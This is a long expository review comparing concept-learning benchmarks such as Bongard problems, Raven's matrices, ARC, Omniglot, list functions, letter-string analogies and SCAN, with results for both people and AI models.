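In *Bongard in Wonderland*, Wüst, Woydt and colleagues (2024) asked eight multimodal models to state the rules of the original 100 Bongard problems. OpenAI's o1 solved the most, 43, followed by Claude 3.5 Sonnet with 31. Twenty people attempted 99 of the problems and solved about 47 on average. The best of them solved 68.

People and models found different problems hard. Every model solved fewer than a quarter of the spatial problems, while the highest-scoring people solved more than 60%. No model ever solved problem 8, for which they proposed rules about distorted shapes, symmetry or curved lines. On problems about geometrical concepts, o1 solved about 77% and people averaged 54%, perhaps because some people didn't know terms such as "convex".

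The team then gave each model the correct pair of concepts and asked which one applied to each of the twelve images. Models often failed at this even when they had named the concept themselves. Gemini 2.0 Flash did best, sorting all twelve images correctly for only 30 problems.

Requiring twelve correct answers out of twelve is a strict standard, since a model that judged each image correctly 90% of the time, independently, would get all twelve right in only 28% of problems ($0.9^{12}$). But the errors were systematic. In problem 16, which contrasts clockwise and counterclockwise spirals, Claude and GPT-4o answered "clockwise" for nearly every drawing. In problem 55, the models had to judge where a circle sat relative to a hollow in a shape, but their answers depended on whether the circle was at the left or right of the frame.

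Wüst and colleagues suggest that the models guess a likely rule from the images as a whole without applying it to each one. Another possible explanation is that the models memorized the solutions, which have long been available on a website. A model that recalled a published answer could name a concept it couldn't recognize in the images.

Langenfeld and colleagues checked for memorisation by swapping the two sides of the Bongard problems. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's accuracy at sorting held-out images hardly changed, from 83.5% to 83.8%, and they concluded that memorisation doesn't fully explain the models' performance. This is weak evidence because the sorting task gives the model the correct rule, so remembering the rule wouldn't have helped even before the swap.

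### Guessing a rule and checking it

Finding candidate rules seems to have been easier for these models than choosing the right one. When Wüst and colleagues let o1 list several possible rules, the list included the right one for 72 of the 100 problems, but o1 solved 44. Both counts required success in two of three attempts.

Langenfeld and colleagues built a system that checks rules separately from proposing them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet proposes twelve rules for a problem and writes short programs to test them on the images. Problem 11, for example, contrasts elongated shapes with compact ones. A program can measure how close each shape is to a circle, but it needs a cut-off between the two groups. The model suggests a range for the cut-off, and an optimisation procedure finds the value in that range that sorts the images best. If no program works well enough, the model judges the images directly.

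This raised Claude's total from 44 problems to 51, slightly above the human average. The programs helped most with spatial problems and did worse than Claude's own judgement on number problems, where each image may need to be divided into parts differently. The system also had the solutions to several other Bongard problems as examples, so its lead over the average person means little.

Newer models are still much better at selecting a rule than at stating it. Xu and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-6-Sol on Bongard-Forge100k problems whose rules combine two conditions, such as "more outlined than filled objects, and the filled objects are above". The counterexamples designed as near misses each satisfy one condition and violate the other. GPT-6-Sol picked the right rule from a list in 84.1% of these problems but stated it correctly in only 5.3%. On the other test problems, most of which have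 simpler rules, the figures were 68.8% and 21.3%.

Part of this gap comes from the format, because a solver who has noticed only one of the two conditions can often pick the right option but will state an incomplete rule. GPT-6-Sol could use the combined rules when it was given them. Given a rule in words, it wrote programs that drew scenes, and 83.4% of the scenes fitted the rule, although this test had only 24 rules.

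The 5.3% may also be too low. A small language model graded the explanations and agreed with human graders on 94% of a sample of 400. A grader that rejected everything would agree about as often if nearly all the explanations were wrong, so the 94% doesn't show how many good explanations the model missed.

### What a negative example rules out

Ogata, Nishimura and Nakashima (2026), in *What Makes a Gavagai?*, work out exactly how counterexamples narrow a concept. The title refers to a thought experiment by the philosopher W. V. O. Quine, in which a visiting linguist hears a native speaker say "gavagai" as a rabbit runs past and can't tell whether the word means the rabbit, a part of it or something else.

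Let $V(I)$ be the set of attributes in image $I$. A concept is a set of attributes, and an image is an example of it if it has them all. After one positive image $I^+$ and some negative images $I_j^-$, the concepts that remain possible are:

$$\mathcal{H} = \{\, h \subseteq V(I^+) : h \neq \emptyset,\ h \not\subseteq V(I_j^-) \text{ for every } j \,\}$$

Suppose the positive image is a cat-shaped animal with fur and stripes. The concept could be any one of these three attributes, any pair of them, or all three, which makes seven possibilities. If the negative image is a dog-shaped animal with fur and stripes, it rules out "fur", "stripes" and "fur and stripes". The four remaining concepts all include the cat shape. If the solver also knows that the concept is a single attribute, only "cat-shaped" is left.

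A weaker negative shares only one attribute with the positive. A dog shape with fur and spots rules out only "fur", so the solver has to combine it with a second negative that rules out "stripes". Most of the models that Ogata and colleagues tested did worse with weaker negatives, but Google's Gemini 4 Argon did almost equally well with both kinds.

The strongest models had more trouble working out what sort of concept to look for. With no guidance, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra reached 71.4% and Gemini 4 Argon 74.8%, where guessing gives 50%. When told that the concept was a single shape, texture or pattern, they reached 88.6% and 90.4%. Ogata and colleagues interpret this as a failure to construct the right set of hypotheses. But without the hint, "cat-shaped and striped" also fits the examples, and a model that chose it would reasonably reject a spotted cat. Some of the errors may therefore be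 due to the puzzle's ambiguity.

Contrast also lets a designer control how fine a distinction the solver must make. In a second test, the positive image showed one of 297 newly described species. GPT-6.1 Terra recognised other photographs of the species with 97.5% accuracy when the negatives belonged to the same phylum, the broadest grouping in the test. Its accuracy fell to 75.7% when the negatives belonged to the same genus.

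### A matrix with one cell missing

A Raven's matrix is a 3 × 3 arrangement of figures with the bottom-right one missing. The solver works out how the figures change along the rows or columns and picks the missing one, usually from eight options. Here is an invented matrix, with words in place of pictures:

| | | |
|---|---|---|
| 1 white circle | 2 white squares | 3 white triangles |
| 2 grey squares | 3 grey triangles | 4 grey circles |
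| 3 black triangles | 4 black circles | ? |

Three rules apply at once. The number rises by one from left to right, the colour stays the same within a row, and each row has one figure of each shape. The missing cell therefore contains five black squares.

Psychologists use Raven's matrices to measure fluid intelligence, the ability to solve new problems without relying on learned knowledge. Like ARC, the test avoids language. Its rules come from a small vocabulary of constancy, progression and a few logical operations on shape, size, number and colour. Mitchell describes a symbolic program that solved 56 of the 60 problems in one standard version by comparing descriptions of the figures. The program had a built-in list of attributes and relations to look for, and people had already divided the pictures into objects. A fixed list was enough for most of these problems, whereas Depeweg's program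 could express only 39 of Bongard's problems.

Raven's sixty problems are too few to train a deep network, so researchers wrote programs to generate more. One generated set, Procedurally Generated Matrices (PGM), has 1.2 million training puzzles and 200,000 test puzzles. For each puzzle, the generator picks one to four rules, each combining a relation, a type of object and an attribute, such as a progression in the number of shapes. It then fills in the other details so that they form no accidental pattern. The best network in the original study, WReN, chose the correct answer in 63% of the test puzzles, compared with 12.5% for guessing. The networks did notably worse on versions of PGM that test extrapolation. *I-RAVEN-X* (2025) applies the same kind of test to language models.

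The 2019 RAVEN paper criticizes PGM's puzzles for being too much alike. RAVEN's 70,000 generated puzzles use seven layouts, including one figure inside another and grids of small figures. WReN scored only 15% on them, while college students averaged 84%. The greater variety may not be the only reason for WReN's low score, because it had 42,000 puzzles to learn from instead of PGM's 1.2 million.

### How RAVEN's wrong answers gave away the right one

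RAVEN's generator made each wrong option by changing one attribute of the correct answer. For the invented matrix, it might have produced these options:

```
A  4 black squares      E  5 black squares
B  5 grey squares       F  2 black squares
C  5 black circles      G  5 white squares
D  3 black squares      H  5 black triangles
```

A solver can find the answer to this problem without looking at the matrix, by taking the most common value of each attribute among the eight options. Five options have five figures, six have black figures and six have squares, so the answer is five black squares, which is option E. This works because the generator made the other options from the correct one, so they all resemble it.

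Another team confirmed that a network could exploit this. As Mitchell recounts, they trained one on the eight answer options without the matrix, and it reached about 90% accuracy. The students had scored lower with the whole puzzle.

The team's repaired version, Impartial-RAVEN or I-RAVEN, keeps the matrices and replaces the answer options. A balanced set for the example could contain all eight combinations of two numbers (five and four), two colours (black and grey) and two shapes (squares and circles). Each value then appears in four options, so the vote on every attribute is tied and the solver needs the matrix to decide.

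The repair showed that some earlier successes had been misleading. Małkiński and Mańdziuk give the example of CoPINet, a network that solved RAVEN almost perfectly but did much worse on I-RAVEN. Other networks later passed the human average of 84% on the repaired versions. However, that average comes from the original RAVEN, and people may not score the same with different wrong options.

A balanced set of options doesn't guarantee that a network has learned the concept either. The two networks that Odouard and Mitchell tested score each option separately, so they couldn't have found the answer by comparing the options. Yet their accuracy fell to 44% and 68% on 80 new problems about progressions, much as it did on the new problems about sameness. The networks had trained on progressions, but the new problems used the concept in different ways, such as a change in the size of an outer figure.

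### Side by side with ARC

| | Bongard problems | Generated Raven sets | ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the solver sees | Images with and without the concept | Eight cells of a pattern | A few before-and-after pairs |
| Answer | A sentence, or yes or no in most later sets | One of eight pictures | A complete grid |
| Practice puzzles | None for the originals, 9,300 for Bongard-LOGO | 42,000 for RAVEN, 1.2 million for PGM | 400 for the first generation, 1,000 for the second |
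| Test puzzles | Public for the originals | New puzzles from the same generator | Withheld puzzles with new rules |

The figure of 9,300 comes from Holzinger, Saranti and colleagues (2023), in *Toward human-level concept learning*.

ARC is better protected against the kind of shortcut that undermined RAVEN, because it offers no answer options to compare. Multiple choice also inflated scores on Bongard's problems. When Wüst and colleagues gave o1 ten pairs of rules to choose from, the number of problems it solved rose from 43 to 91. The wrong options were solutions to other Bongard problems, so o1 could have eliminated many of them without understanding the right one. With all 100 pairs to choose from, it solved 57. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) measures this effect for matrices by presenting text puzzles both with eight options and with a free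 answer.

Training helps more on Raven-style matrices than on ARC. A network trained on 42,000 RAVEN puzzles has already seen every kind of rule in the test, and only the combinations and details are new. Developers also train on generated ARC-style puzzles, but ARC's withheld tasks have new rules. There are too few original Bongard problems to train on, but anyone can look up the answers.

ARC is a weaker test of whether a solver can state a concept. To collect rule descriptions for ConceptARC, researchers had to ask solvers for them separately. ARC is also a weaker test of whether a solver can tell a concept from its near misses, because its format doesn't require counterexamples.

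ARC also requires less visual perception. Its grids consist of square cells, so they have no smooth curves, and models nearly always receive them as numerals. A high ARC score is therefore poor evidence that a model could see which way a drawn spiral turns.

The generated sets also allow more precise measurement. A score of 60% on 120 ARC tasks has a margin of sampling error of about nine percentage points either way, compared with less than one point for the same score on RAVEN's 14,000 test puzzles. With so many puzzles, researchers can vary one thing at a time, as Ogata and colleagues did with their negatives, and find out which change causes a model to fail. But that precision applies only to the kinds of rule the generator can produce, and generating more puzzles reduces sampling error without adding new kinds of rule.

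## How do tests with characters, lists and letter strings compare with ARC?

ARC grids, Bongard problems and Raven's matrices are puzzles about shapes. Researchers also study concept learning with handwritten characters, lists of numbers and strings of letters. These tests can measure what an ARC score does not, such as how many examples a solver needs to learn the rule.

### Learning a character from one example

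Someone who sees a letter from an unfamiliar alphabet once can usually recognise it in another person's handwriting. Omniglot, a dataset that Brenden Lake, Ruslan Salakhutdinov and Joshua Tenenbaum released in 2015, tests whether a machine can do the same. It has 1,623 characters from 50 writing systems, some of them fictional. According to *Contrastive-to-Self-Supervised* (2026), 20 people drew each character. The dataset includes their pen movements as well as the finished images.

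Recognition is only one of five tasks. In their review of the first three years, Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum (2019), in *The Omniglot challenge*, ask for a single system that does all five as well as people do:

- find a new character among 20 from the same alphabet, after seeing it once in someone else's handwriting
- work out the strokes that make up a character
- draw new examples of it
- invent another character that could belong to the same alphabet
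- invent a character freely

The idea isn't specific to writing. *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (2016) illustrates the same abilities with an unfamiliar two-wheeled vehicle.

Lake and his co-authors also wrote a program for these tasks, Bayesian program learning (BPL), which represents a character as a procedure for drawing it. For an invented character that looks like a post with a hook on its right side, the procedure might be:

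```
stroke 1:  straight line, downwards
stroke 2:  start halfway down stroke 1, go right, then curve up
```

BPL gets only the image and has to infer the procedure. It looks for one that would probably produce such an image and that is also plausible in itself, given the strokes and joins it has met in other alphabets:

$$P(\text{procedure} \mid \text{image}) \propto P(\text{image} \mid \text{procedure}) \times P(\text{procedure})$$

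Once BPL has the procedure, it can use that procedure for the other tasks. The list of strokes is the answer to the second task. Running the procedure again with small random variations gives a new example. To recognise the character, BPL picks whichever of the 20 candidate images the procedure would be most likely to produce. A longer hook changes many pixels but hardly changes the procedure, so it has little effect on recognition. To create a new character, BPL combines familiar pieces into a new procedure.

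People made errors on at most 4.5% of the recognition problems, and they might have done better with more time or a reward. BPL's error rate was 3.3% according to the review's table and 4.5% according to its discussion. For the other tasks, judges tried to tell BPL's work from people's, so guessing would give 50% correct. The judges scored 52% on new examples, 49% on characters for a given alphabet, 51% on freely invented characters and 59% on strokes.

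By 2019, most work on Omniglot had focused on recognition, often in an easier form. In one popular version, the candidates came from different alphabets, and researchers quadrupled the number of training characters by counting rotated ones as new. A prototypical network, a type of neural network, had an error rate of 4.0% on this version and 13.7% when Lake and colleagues retrained it for the original task. With five training alphabets instead of 30, its error rate was about 30%, compared with about 4% for BPL. Nobody had yet attempted all five tasks with a new system. Researchers have since used the data for other purposes, such as training networks to judge how similar two scripts are.

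BPL's advantage came partly from its designers, who built in the idea that characters consist of strokes and trained it on recorded pen movements, while the networks learned from images alone. This knowledge would count as priors in Chollet's formula and lower BPL's score. Lake and colleagues reply that people don't learn characters from scratch either, and that most people have learned to write in only one or a few alphabets, far fewer than 30. Both points seem right, so it is hard to say which system learned more efficiently.

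ARC itself has nothing like the other four tasks, although Beger, Yi and Mitchell added some similar ones in *PotARCin*.

### Finding the rule for a list

A list function turns one list of numbers into another. Rule, Piantadosi and colleagues (2024), in *Symbolic metaprogram search improves learning efficiency and explains rule learning in humans*, tested 389 people on 100 of them. Participants saw an input, typed the output they expected and then saw the correct one, for eleven rounds. Here are three examples of one function:

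```
[7, 9, 0, 2, 6, 8, 3, 4, 6]      becomes  [0, 9, 7, 4, 6, 3]
[1, 7, 8, 2, 5, 6, 1]            becomes  [8, 7, 1, 4, 5, 1]
[6, 7, 1, 3, 2, 0, 8, 9, 4, 5]   becomes  [1, 7, 6, 4, 2, 8]
```

Each output starts with the first three input numbers in reverse, followed by a 4. The 4 must be a fixed part of the rule rather than a copy of the eighth input number, because the second input has only seven numbers and none of them is a 4. The second input is also too short for the 6 in the first output to come from the ninth position, so it must come from the fifth. The full rule is to take the third, second and first numbers, then a 4, then the fifth and seventh numbers.

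About half the participants never found this rule, and the others usually needed three to five examples. Nearly everyone needed three or fewer examples for a function that repeats each number. Average accuracy was 52% across all functions, ranging from 4% on the hardest to 87% on the easiest. Programming experience made little difference, with people who had none averaging 49% and those who had a lot averaging 53%.

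Rule and colleagues compared these results with several programs that search for a rule, as many ARC solvers do. Their own, MPL, can use operations that rewrite a draft rule as well as operations on lists. For the function above, it can store the examples as separate rules and then merge them, keeping what they share and replacing what differs with variables. That gives the answer with very little search:

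```
[a, b, c, d, e, f, g, ...]  becomes  [c, b, a, 4, e, g]
```

With 500,000 search steps per round, MPL and an older program called Fleet both did about as well as people. With 5,000 steps, Fleet did much worse, while MPL kept most of its performance. MPL stayed within the human range even with 20 steps. Its performance with so few steps matters because three quarters of people's answers took less than 30 seconds, which is enough time to consider at most 60 rules if each takes half a second or more.

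MPL's rewriting operations suit some functions much better than others, though. MPL got no answers right on twelve of the functions, all of which involve repeating a step along the list. They include reversing a list and adding up its numbers, on which people averaged well over 50%. Wind's 2020 program had the same weakness on ARC.

Language models can suggest rules without a fixed set of operations. In *Analysis of Error Sources in LLM-based Hypothesis Search for Few-Shot Rule Induction*, Parab, Lu and colleagues (2025) had a model write 64 possible rules in English, condense them to eight, and turn those into programs, which software tested on the examples. This method did about as well as people but took up to 257 model calls per problem. GPT-4o did worse when it wrote a program directly. When none of the 64 English rules was right, the final program still gave the correct answer to the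 next input 37% of the time. Debugging may have corrected the rule in some of those programs, and others may have worked only by luck.

In *Induction and Inquiry via Probabilistic Reasoning over Language and Code*, Piriyakulkij, Acquaviva and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4 to imitate people rather than to get the highest score. Their system keeps several candidate rules, each with an English description and a program, and revises them after every example. With only five proposals at a time, it was better than MPL with 500,000 steps at predicting which of 250 list functions people would find hard.

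The same system also reproduces how the order of examples affects people's guesses. People who see the numbers 30, 31 and 33 first tend to settle on "numbers around 30" and stick to it even after seeing 24, 21, 36 and 39. If the 31 comes near the end, they settle on multiples of three and ignore the 31. ARC's grid puzzles can't show this effect because the solver gets all the demonstrations at once.

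Reasoning models do better on list functions than models that answer directly. In *Heuristic Classification of Thoughts Prompting (HCoT)* (2026), GPT-4o solved 34.8% of the 250 functions with an ordinary prompt, DeepSeek-V3 solved 60.4%, and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 solved 76.0%. A set of 24 hand-written rule templates raised R1's score to 81.2%. All three models date from January 2025 or earlier, so current ones probably score higher. These scores can't be compared fairly with the human average of 52%, which covers only 100 of the functions and includes answers that people gave after seeing very few examples.

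### When several concepts fit

In most of these tests, the designer has one rule in mind and hopes the examples point to it. In *CURI*, Vedantam, Szlam and colleagues (2020) deliberately leave the concept uncertain. The solver sees five scenes that fit a concept and 20 that don't, then judges whether new scenes fit it. In one of their examples, the fitting scenes could illustrate "all objects are blue and have the same size", "all objects have the same colour" or "there are fewer than four objects".

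Suppose a new scene contains three red objects. It fits the second and third concepts but not the first. An ideal solver wouldn't pick one concept and ignore the others. It would add up the probabilities of all the concepts $h$ that the new scene $u$ fits, given the examples $D$:

$$P(\text{yes} \mid u, D) = \sum_h P(\text{yes} \mid h, u)\, P(h \mid D)$$

If the examples make the three concepts 60%, 30% and 10% likely, the probability that the red scene belongs is 40%. The solver should answer no, but without much confidence.

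Vedantam and colleagues calculated the score such an ideal solver would get and compared neural networks with it. The networks scored lower even when every concept in the test had also appeared in training, so unfamiliar concepts can't be the only reason. For tests with new concepts, the researchers also calculated the score of a solver that reasons perfectly but considers only the training concepts. The difference between the two ideal scores, which they call the compositionality gap, measures how much a test depends on forming new concepts. The best networks usually scored between the two, but they did worse than both on new combinations involving counting. These networks are from 2020, so their scores are weak evidence about current models.

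ARC gives a solver two attempts at a puzzle, so it can submit answers based on two different readings, but it can't mark one as more likely. CURI's accuracy score doesn't reward well-judged confidence either, but a second score, based on how the solver ranks thousands of scenes, partly does.

### If *abcd* becomes *abce*, what does *ijkl* become?

In one letter-string problem, *abcd* changes to *abce*, and the solver must change *ijkl* in the same way. Most people answer *ijkm*, replacing the last letter with the next one in the alphabet. But *ijke* also follows a rule, "replace the last letter with *e*", and so does leaving *ijkl* unchanged, if the rule is "replace *d* with *e*". The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter proposed such letter strings as a miniature world for studying analogy. With Melanie Mitchell, he built Copycat, a program that solves these problems by gradually assembling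 a description of each string from concepts such as "last" and "successor".

Copycat can swap a concept for a related one when the obvious rule doesn't work. If *abc* becomes *abd*, the obvious rule is to replace the last letter with its successor, but this fails for *xyz* because *z* has no successor. One elegant answer is *wyz*, which treats *xyz* as a mirror image of *abc*, so "last" becomes "first" and "successor" becomes "predecessor".

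In 2023 Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu reported that GPT-3, without any training for the task, had beaten 57 undergraduates on most types of letter-string problem. They concluded that an ability to reason by analogy had emerged in the model. Damian Hodel and Jevin West objected in *Response* (2023) that a general ability shouldn't depend on the usual order of the alphabet, and found that GPT-3 did worse when they shuffled it.

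Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested letter-string analogies with altered alphabets more thoroughly. In one alphabet, *b* and *u* have changed places, so *b* comes after *t*. If *fgh* becomes *fgi*, then *rst* should become *rsb*. They reordered up to 20 letters and also used alphabets made of symbols. On the simplest problems, people averaged 75% over all the alphabets, GPT-3 49% and GPT-4 45%. The models got worse as more letters moved, while people did about equally well. The human advantage was much smaller on harder problems, where the second string also differed in some other way, such as having every letter doubled. On these, people averaged 36% and GPT-4 27%.

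Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024) replied to an early version of this work in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*. They argue that the models were failing at counting rather than at analogy, since a shuffled alphabet requires them to work out each letter's position in a list. When GPT-4 could write and run code, it did so to find the positions, without being told to, and performed about as well as people.

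In their experiment, however, GPT-4 was also free to reason at length when it used code, and usually did, whereas without code it had to give its answer with no explanation. The improvement could have come from either the ability to count or the freedom to reason.

Two other results suggest that counting wasn't the whole problem. Lewis and Mitchell also used matrix puzzles made of digits, which require no counting through an alphabet. When they moved the empty cell from the bottom right to a random position, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 81% to 48%, while people's rose slightly, from 72% to 77%. The second result comes from *Can large language models generalize analogy solving like children can?* (Stevenson, Pafford and colleagues, 2024), which tested adults, children aged seven to nine and four language models on easy letter-string problems in the Latin alphabet, the Greek alphabet and an invented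 list of symbols.

| | Latin | Greek | Symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 88% | 91% | 89% |
| Children | 62% | 66% | 67% |
| GPT-4o | 85% | 63% | 48% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 79% | 74% | 27% |
| Claude 3.5 | 68% | 62% | 46% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 60% | 39% | 14% |

In a separate check, Claude 3.5 named the letters or symbols just before and after a given one about equally well in all three alphabets. It still did worse on analogies in the less familiar alphabets, so it could find the next symbol but didn't always use it correctly. However, Stevenson and colleagues limited every answer to ten tokens, which left the models no room to reason. *Analogical Reasoning Inside Large Language Models* (2025) found that the accuracy of Llama 3.1 70B also fell as the alphabet moved further from the usual order.

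The best models no longer have this difficulty. Long, Xu and Parhi (2026), in *Alphabet-Sequence Analogical Reasoning Across Large Language Models*, gave five recent models problems in the shuffled alphabet from Webb and colleagues' reply. The letters that mattered were next to each other in the alphabet in half the problems and two places apart in the rest.

| Model | Next to each other | Two places apart |
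|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high effort | 99.2% | 97.3% |
| Kimi-K3 | 90.5% | 85.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 80.7% | 76.0% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 64.3% | 62.7% |
| GLM-5.3 | 58.7% | 29.5% |

In Webb and colleagues' study, people averaged 51.5% when the letters were two places apart, and four of the five models beat that figure. The problems all use one alphabet, public since 2023, and some models may have trained on it. Such training can't easily explain GPT-5.4's whole result, because its score on the easier half rose from 89.3% at low reasoning effort to 99.2% at high.

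Average scores also hide some odd failures. When letters were two places apart, Qwen3.8-27B solved only 3% of the problems that required replacing a wrong letter in a sequence, but about 75% of the rest. A score that close to zero suggests that the model consistently misread this type of problem.

Lewis and Mitchell were right that the models of 2023 and 2024 couldn't solve such analogies robustly when they answered immediately, but those failures didn't show that language models in general can't solve them, as Webb and colleagues correctly argued.

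### Comparing the designs

| | Knowledge assumed | Examples | Rules | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omniglot | Some experience of writing | One | How to draw a character | Choose an image or draw one |
| List functions | Numbers and their order | Up to ten, one at a time | From copying one number to procedures with many steps | A whole list |
| CURI | Properties such as colour, shape and number | 5 that fit and 20 that don't | Properties joined by "and", "or" and "not" | Yes or no |
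| Letter strings | The order of an alphabet | One | Usually one of six changes, sometimes with a twist | A whole string |
| ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 | Basic notions of objects, number and geometry | Typically three | A new rule in each task | A whole grid |

Letter-string problems require more cultural knowledge than ARC does, but researchers can easily change the alphabet while keeping the rule, to test how much a solver depends on what it has memorised. The nearest equivalent for ARC is Beger and colleagues' experiment, which replaced numerals with symbols.

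List functions come closest to what Chollet wanted to measure. People and programs answer after every example, so the results show how quickly each learns a rule. An ARC-AGI-1 score is the same whether a solver needed all three demonstrations or only the first.

ARC is harder to prepare for than the other four tests, because its hidden tasks have new rules. The problems in the other four are all public, and a model that has learned the six common letter-string changes only has to identify which one a problem uses.

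ARC's additional demonstrations also make its scores easier to interpret, because they rule out more alternative rules. A letter-string problem with a single example has a "correct" answer that is partly a matter of convention. Exact scoring counts an answer that follows a different but valid rule as a failure of analogy. Such answers made up 39% of people's wrong answers in Lewis and Mitchell's early tests and 46% of GPT-4's in Webb and colleagues' experiment.

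## Does a learned concept hold outside the conditions it was learned in?

Shuffling the alphabet changes the material of a letter-string problem but not the rule. Several benchmarks apply this idea on a larger scale. Researchers train a system under one set of conditions, change something for the test, and measure how far accuracy falls. They have changed four things, and a system that handles one change can fail badly on another.

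| What changes | In training | In the test | Benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Values | Sizes from the lower half of a scale | Sizes from the upper half | PGM |
| Length | Commands that take up to 22 actions | Commands that take 24 to 48 | SCAN |
| Combinations | "Walk twice", and "jump" on its own | "Jump twice" | SCAN, Compositional-ARC |
| Which features go together | Smiling faces with the word "HAPPY" | Smiling faces with the word "SAD" | HappyFaces, CoinRun |

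All four changes raise the same doubt about whether a system has learned the concept or something tied to its training data.

### Sizes and shades the network never saw

Barrett, Hill and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring abstract reasoning in neural networks*, designed a set of Raven-style matrices (PGM) for this kind of test. PGM has 29 possible rules, such as a progression in the colour of shapes. A program generates every puzzle, so the researchers could keep chosen rules or values out of the training set. They made eight pairs of training and test sets this way.

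Size and colour (shades of grey) each have ten values. For interpolation, the network trained on every second value and the test used the ones in between. For extrapolation, it trained on the lower half of the values and the test used the upper half. The table shows how WReN, their best network, scored on new puzzles of the kind it trained on and on the test puzzles. Guessing would score 12.5%.

| Kept out of training | Puzzles like those in training | Test puzzles |
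|---|---|---|
| No particular rule or value | 63.0% | 62.6% |
| Every second size and colour | 79.0% | 64.4% |
| Some pairs of rules | 63.9% | 41.9% |
| Some pairs of attributes | 46.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven of the 29 rules | 63.4% | 19.0% |
| Rules about the type of line | 59.5% | 14.4% |
| Rules about the colour of shapes | 59.1% | 12.5% |
| The upper half of sizes and colours | 69.3% | 17.2% |

Accuracy fell most on extrapolation, to 17.2%. This is lower than the 22.4% that another network scored on the ordinary test set when given only the eight answer options and not the matrix.

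Barrett and colleagues suspect a problem of perception. The interpolation and extrapolation puzzles have the same rules, so WReN may have been unable to interpret shapes larger or shades more extreme than any in its training. That can't explain why it did no better than guessing on the colour of shapes, where the shades weren't new and it had already learned rules about the colours of lines. The colour of a shape had never mattered in its training puzzles, so WReN had probably learned, reasonably, to ignore it.

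Barrett and colleagues say that a person who can apply a rule to the colour of lines could almost certainly apply it to the colour of shapes, but they didn't test this. They did try the ordinary puzzles informally on a few people. Those with a lot of practice could score over 80%, while newcomers often couldn't answer every question.

Training WReN to also name the relations, objects and attributes in each puzzle raised its accuracy on unfamiliar pairs of rules from 41.9% to 56.3%, and on unfamiliar pairs of attributes from 27.2% to 51.7%. Its accuracy on extrapolation did not improve (15.5%, compared with 17.2% without the extra training). Training a network to identify the parts of a puzzle's rules evidently helps it to recombine them, but doesn't help it to read values it has never seen.

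Later researchers mostly skipped these harder tests. *Deep Learning Methods for Abstract Visual Reasoning*, a 2022 survey, lists 32 methods with PGM results, but only nine of them have results for all eight versions.

One way to handle new values is to build a network that can't use them directly. *Slot Abstractors* (Mondal, Cohen and Webb, 2024) describes a network that separates a picture into objects, compares them with each other, and passes on only the results of the comparisons and the objects' positions. If the rule is that two symbols must match, the comparison should come out the same for new symbols as for familiar ones. In one test, the network trains on puzzles made from five characters and then has to solve puzzles made from 95 others. In another, it trains on small and medium-sized rubber cubes and is tested on large metal spheres and cylinders in different colours. Mondal and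 colleagues report that the design beat earlier ones in most settings. Much of this success comes from the designers' built-in assumption that only relations matter, which would count as a prior in Chollet's formula.

Researchers outside the company that trains a commercial language model cannot keep half the sizes out of its training data. *I-RAVEN-X* instead uses larger matrices and a wider range of values, so a model is less likely to have been trained on similar puzzles. But larger matrices also take more steps to solve, so a lower score could reflect mistakes in the longer calculation as well as a failure to extrapolate.

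### Commands of new lengths and with new words

Lake and Baroni (2017), in *Generalization without Systematicity*, introduced SCAN, a set of 20,910 commands made from 13 English words. A network has to translate each command into a sequence of actions:

```
run twice                    RUN RUN
walk left                    LTURN WALK
walk left after run twice    RUN RUN LTURN WALK
```

They trained several kinds of recurrent network, which read a command one word at a time, and varied what they left out of the training set.

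| Kept out of training | Best network's accuracy |
|---|---|
| A random fifth of the commands | 99.8% |
| All commands that take more than 22 actions | 20.8% |
| All commands that combine "turn left" with other words | 90.3% |
| All commands that combine "jump" with other words | 1.2% |

The networks do very well on the random split. One that trained on only 4% of the commands still got about 93% of the rest right. That result alone would suggest that the network had learned what "twice" and "after" mean.

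The networks did poorly on longer commands partly because they stopped too soon. When Lake and Baroni supplied the correct number of actions, the best network's accuracy rose from 20.8% to 60.2%. Its accuracy still fell as the action sequences grew, from about 96% at 24 actions to 23% at 48.

The gap between "turn left" and "jump" is more revealing. Both commands appeared in training only on their own. But the action for "turn left" was also part of the answers to other commands, such as "walk left", so the network had seen how it fits into longer sequences. The action for "jump" appeared only in the answer to "jump" itself. A person who understands "twice" can follow "jump twice" without first seeing "jump" in combined commands, but the network needed such examples. After training on eight of them, it got 38.3% of the others right, and after 32 it got 88.4%.

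One network correctly carried out "jump right and turn left twice" but failed on "jump right and turn left". It's hard to imagine a person understanding the longer command but not the shorter one.

Lake and Baroni concede that, in the "jump" test, a network may have no evidence that jumping is the same sort of action as walking. People know this from English, which the network hasn't learned. *Jump to better conclusions* (2018), a direct reply, argues that SCAN doesn't necessarily test strong generalisation. The objection seems right about what the score proves, because a network that treats "jump" as a special case has contradicted nothing in its training data, although it has missed the simplest explanation of that data.

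Lake and Baroni found a similar weakness in a small translation system. After they added the sentence "I am daxy" and its French translation to the training data 1,000 times, the system correctly translated only one of eight new sentences containing "daxy". It got all eight right for "tired", which appeared in 80 different constructions in the training data.

SCAN can't easily test a current language model in the same way, because the model has already read many sentences in which people jump twice or turn left. Leaving those commands out of SCAN's training set no longer keeps them from the model. A test can avoid this problem by using invented words.

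### Practice at learning new words

Lake and Baroni's later paper, *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network* (2023), uses invented words and a different way of training a network, called meta-learning for compositionality. The network trains on many episodes, each with its own small language. In one episode, "dax" might mean a green circle, "dax fep" three green circles and "zup" a red circle, and the network has to work out that "zup fep" means three red circles. The words mean something else in the next episode, so memorising them doesn't help, and the network has to get better at working out meanings from the examples it is given.

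Twenty-five people tried the same kind of problem, studying 14 examples and then answering ten new instructions. They were right 80.7% of the time overall, and 72.5% when the answer was longer than any in the examples. The network scored 82.4% overall and 77.8% on the longer answers.

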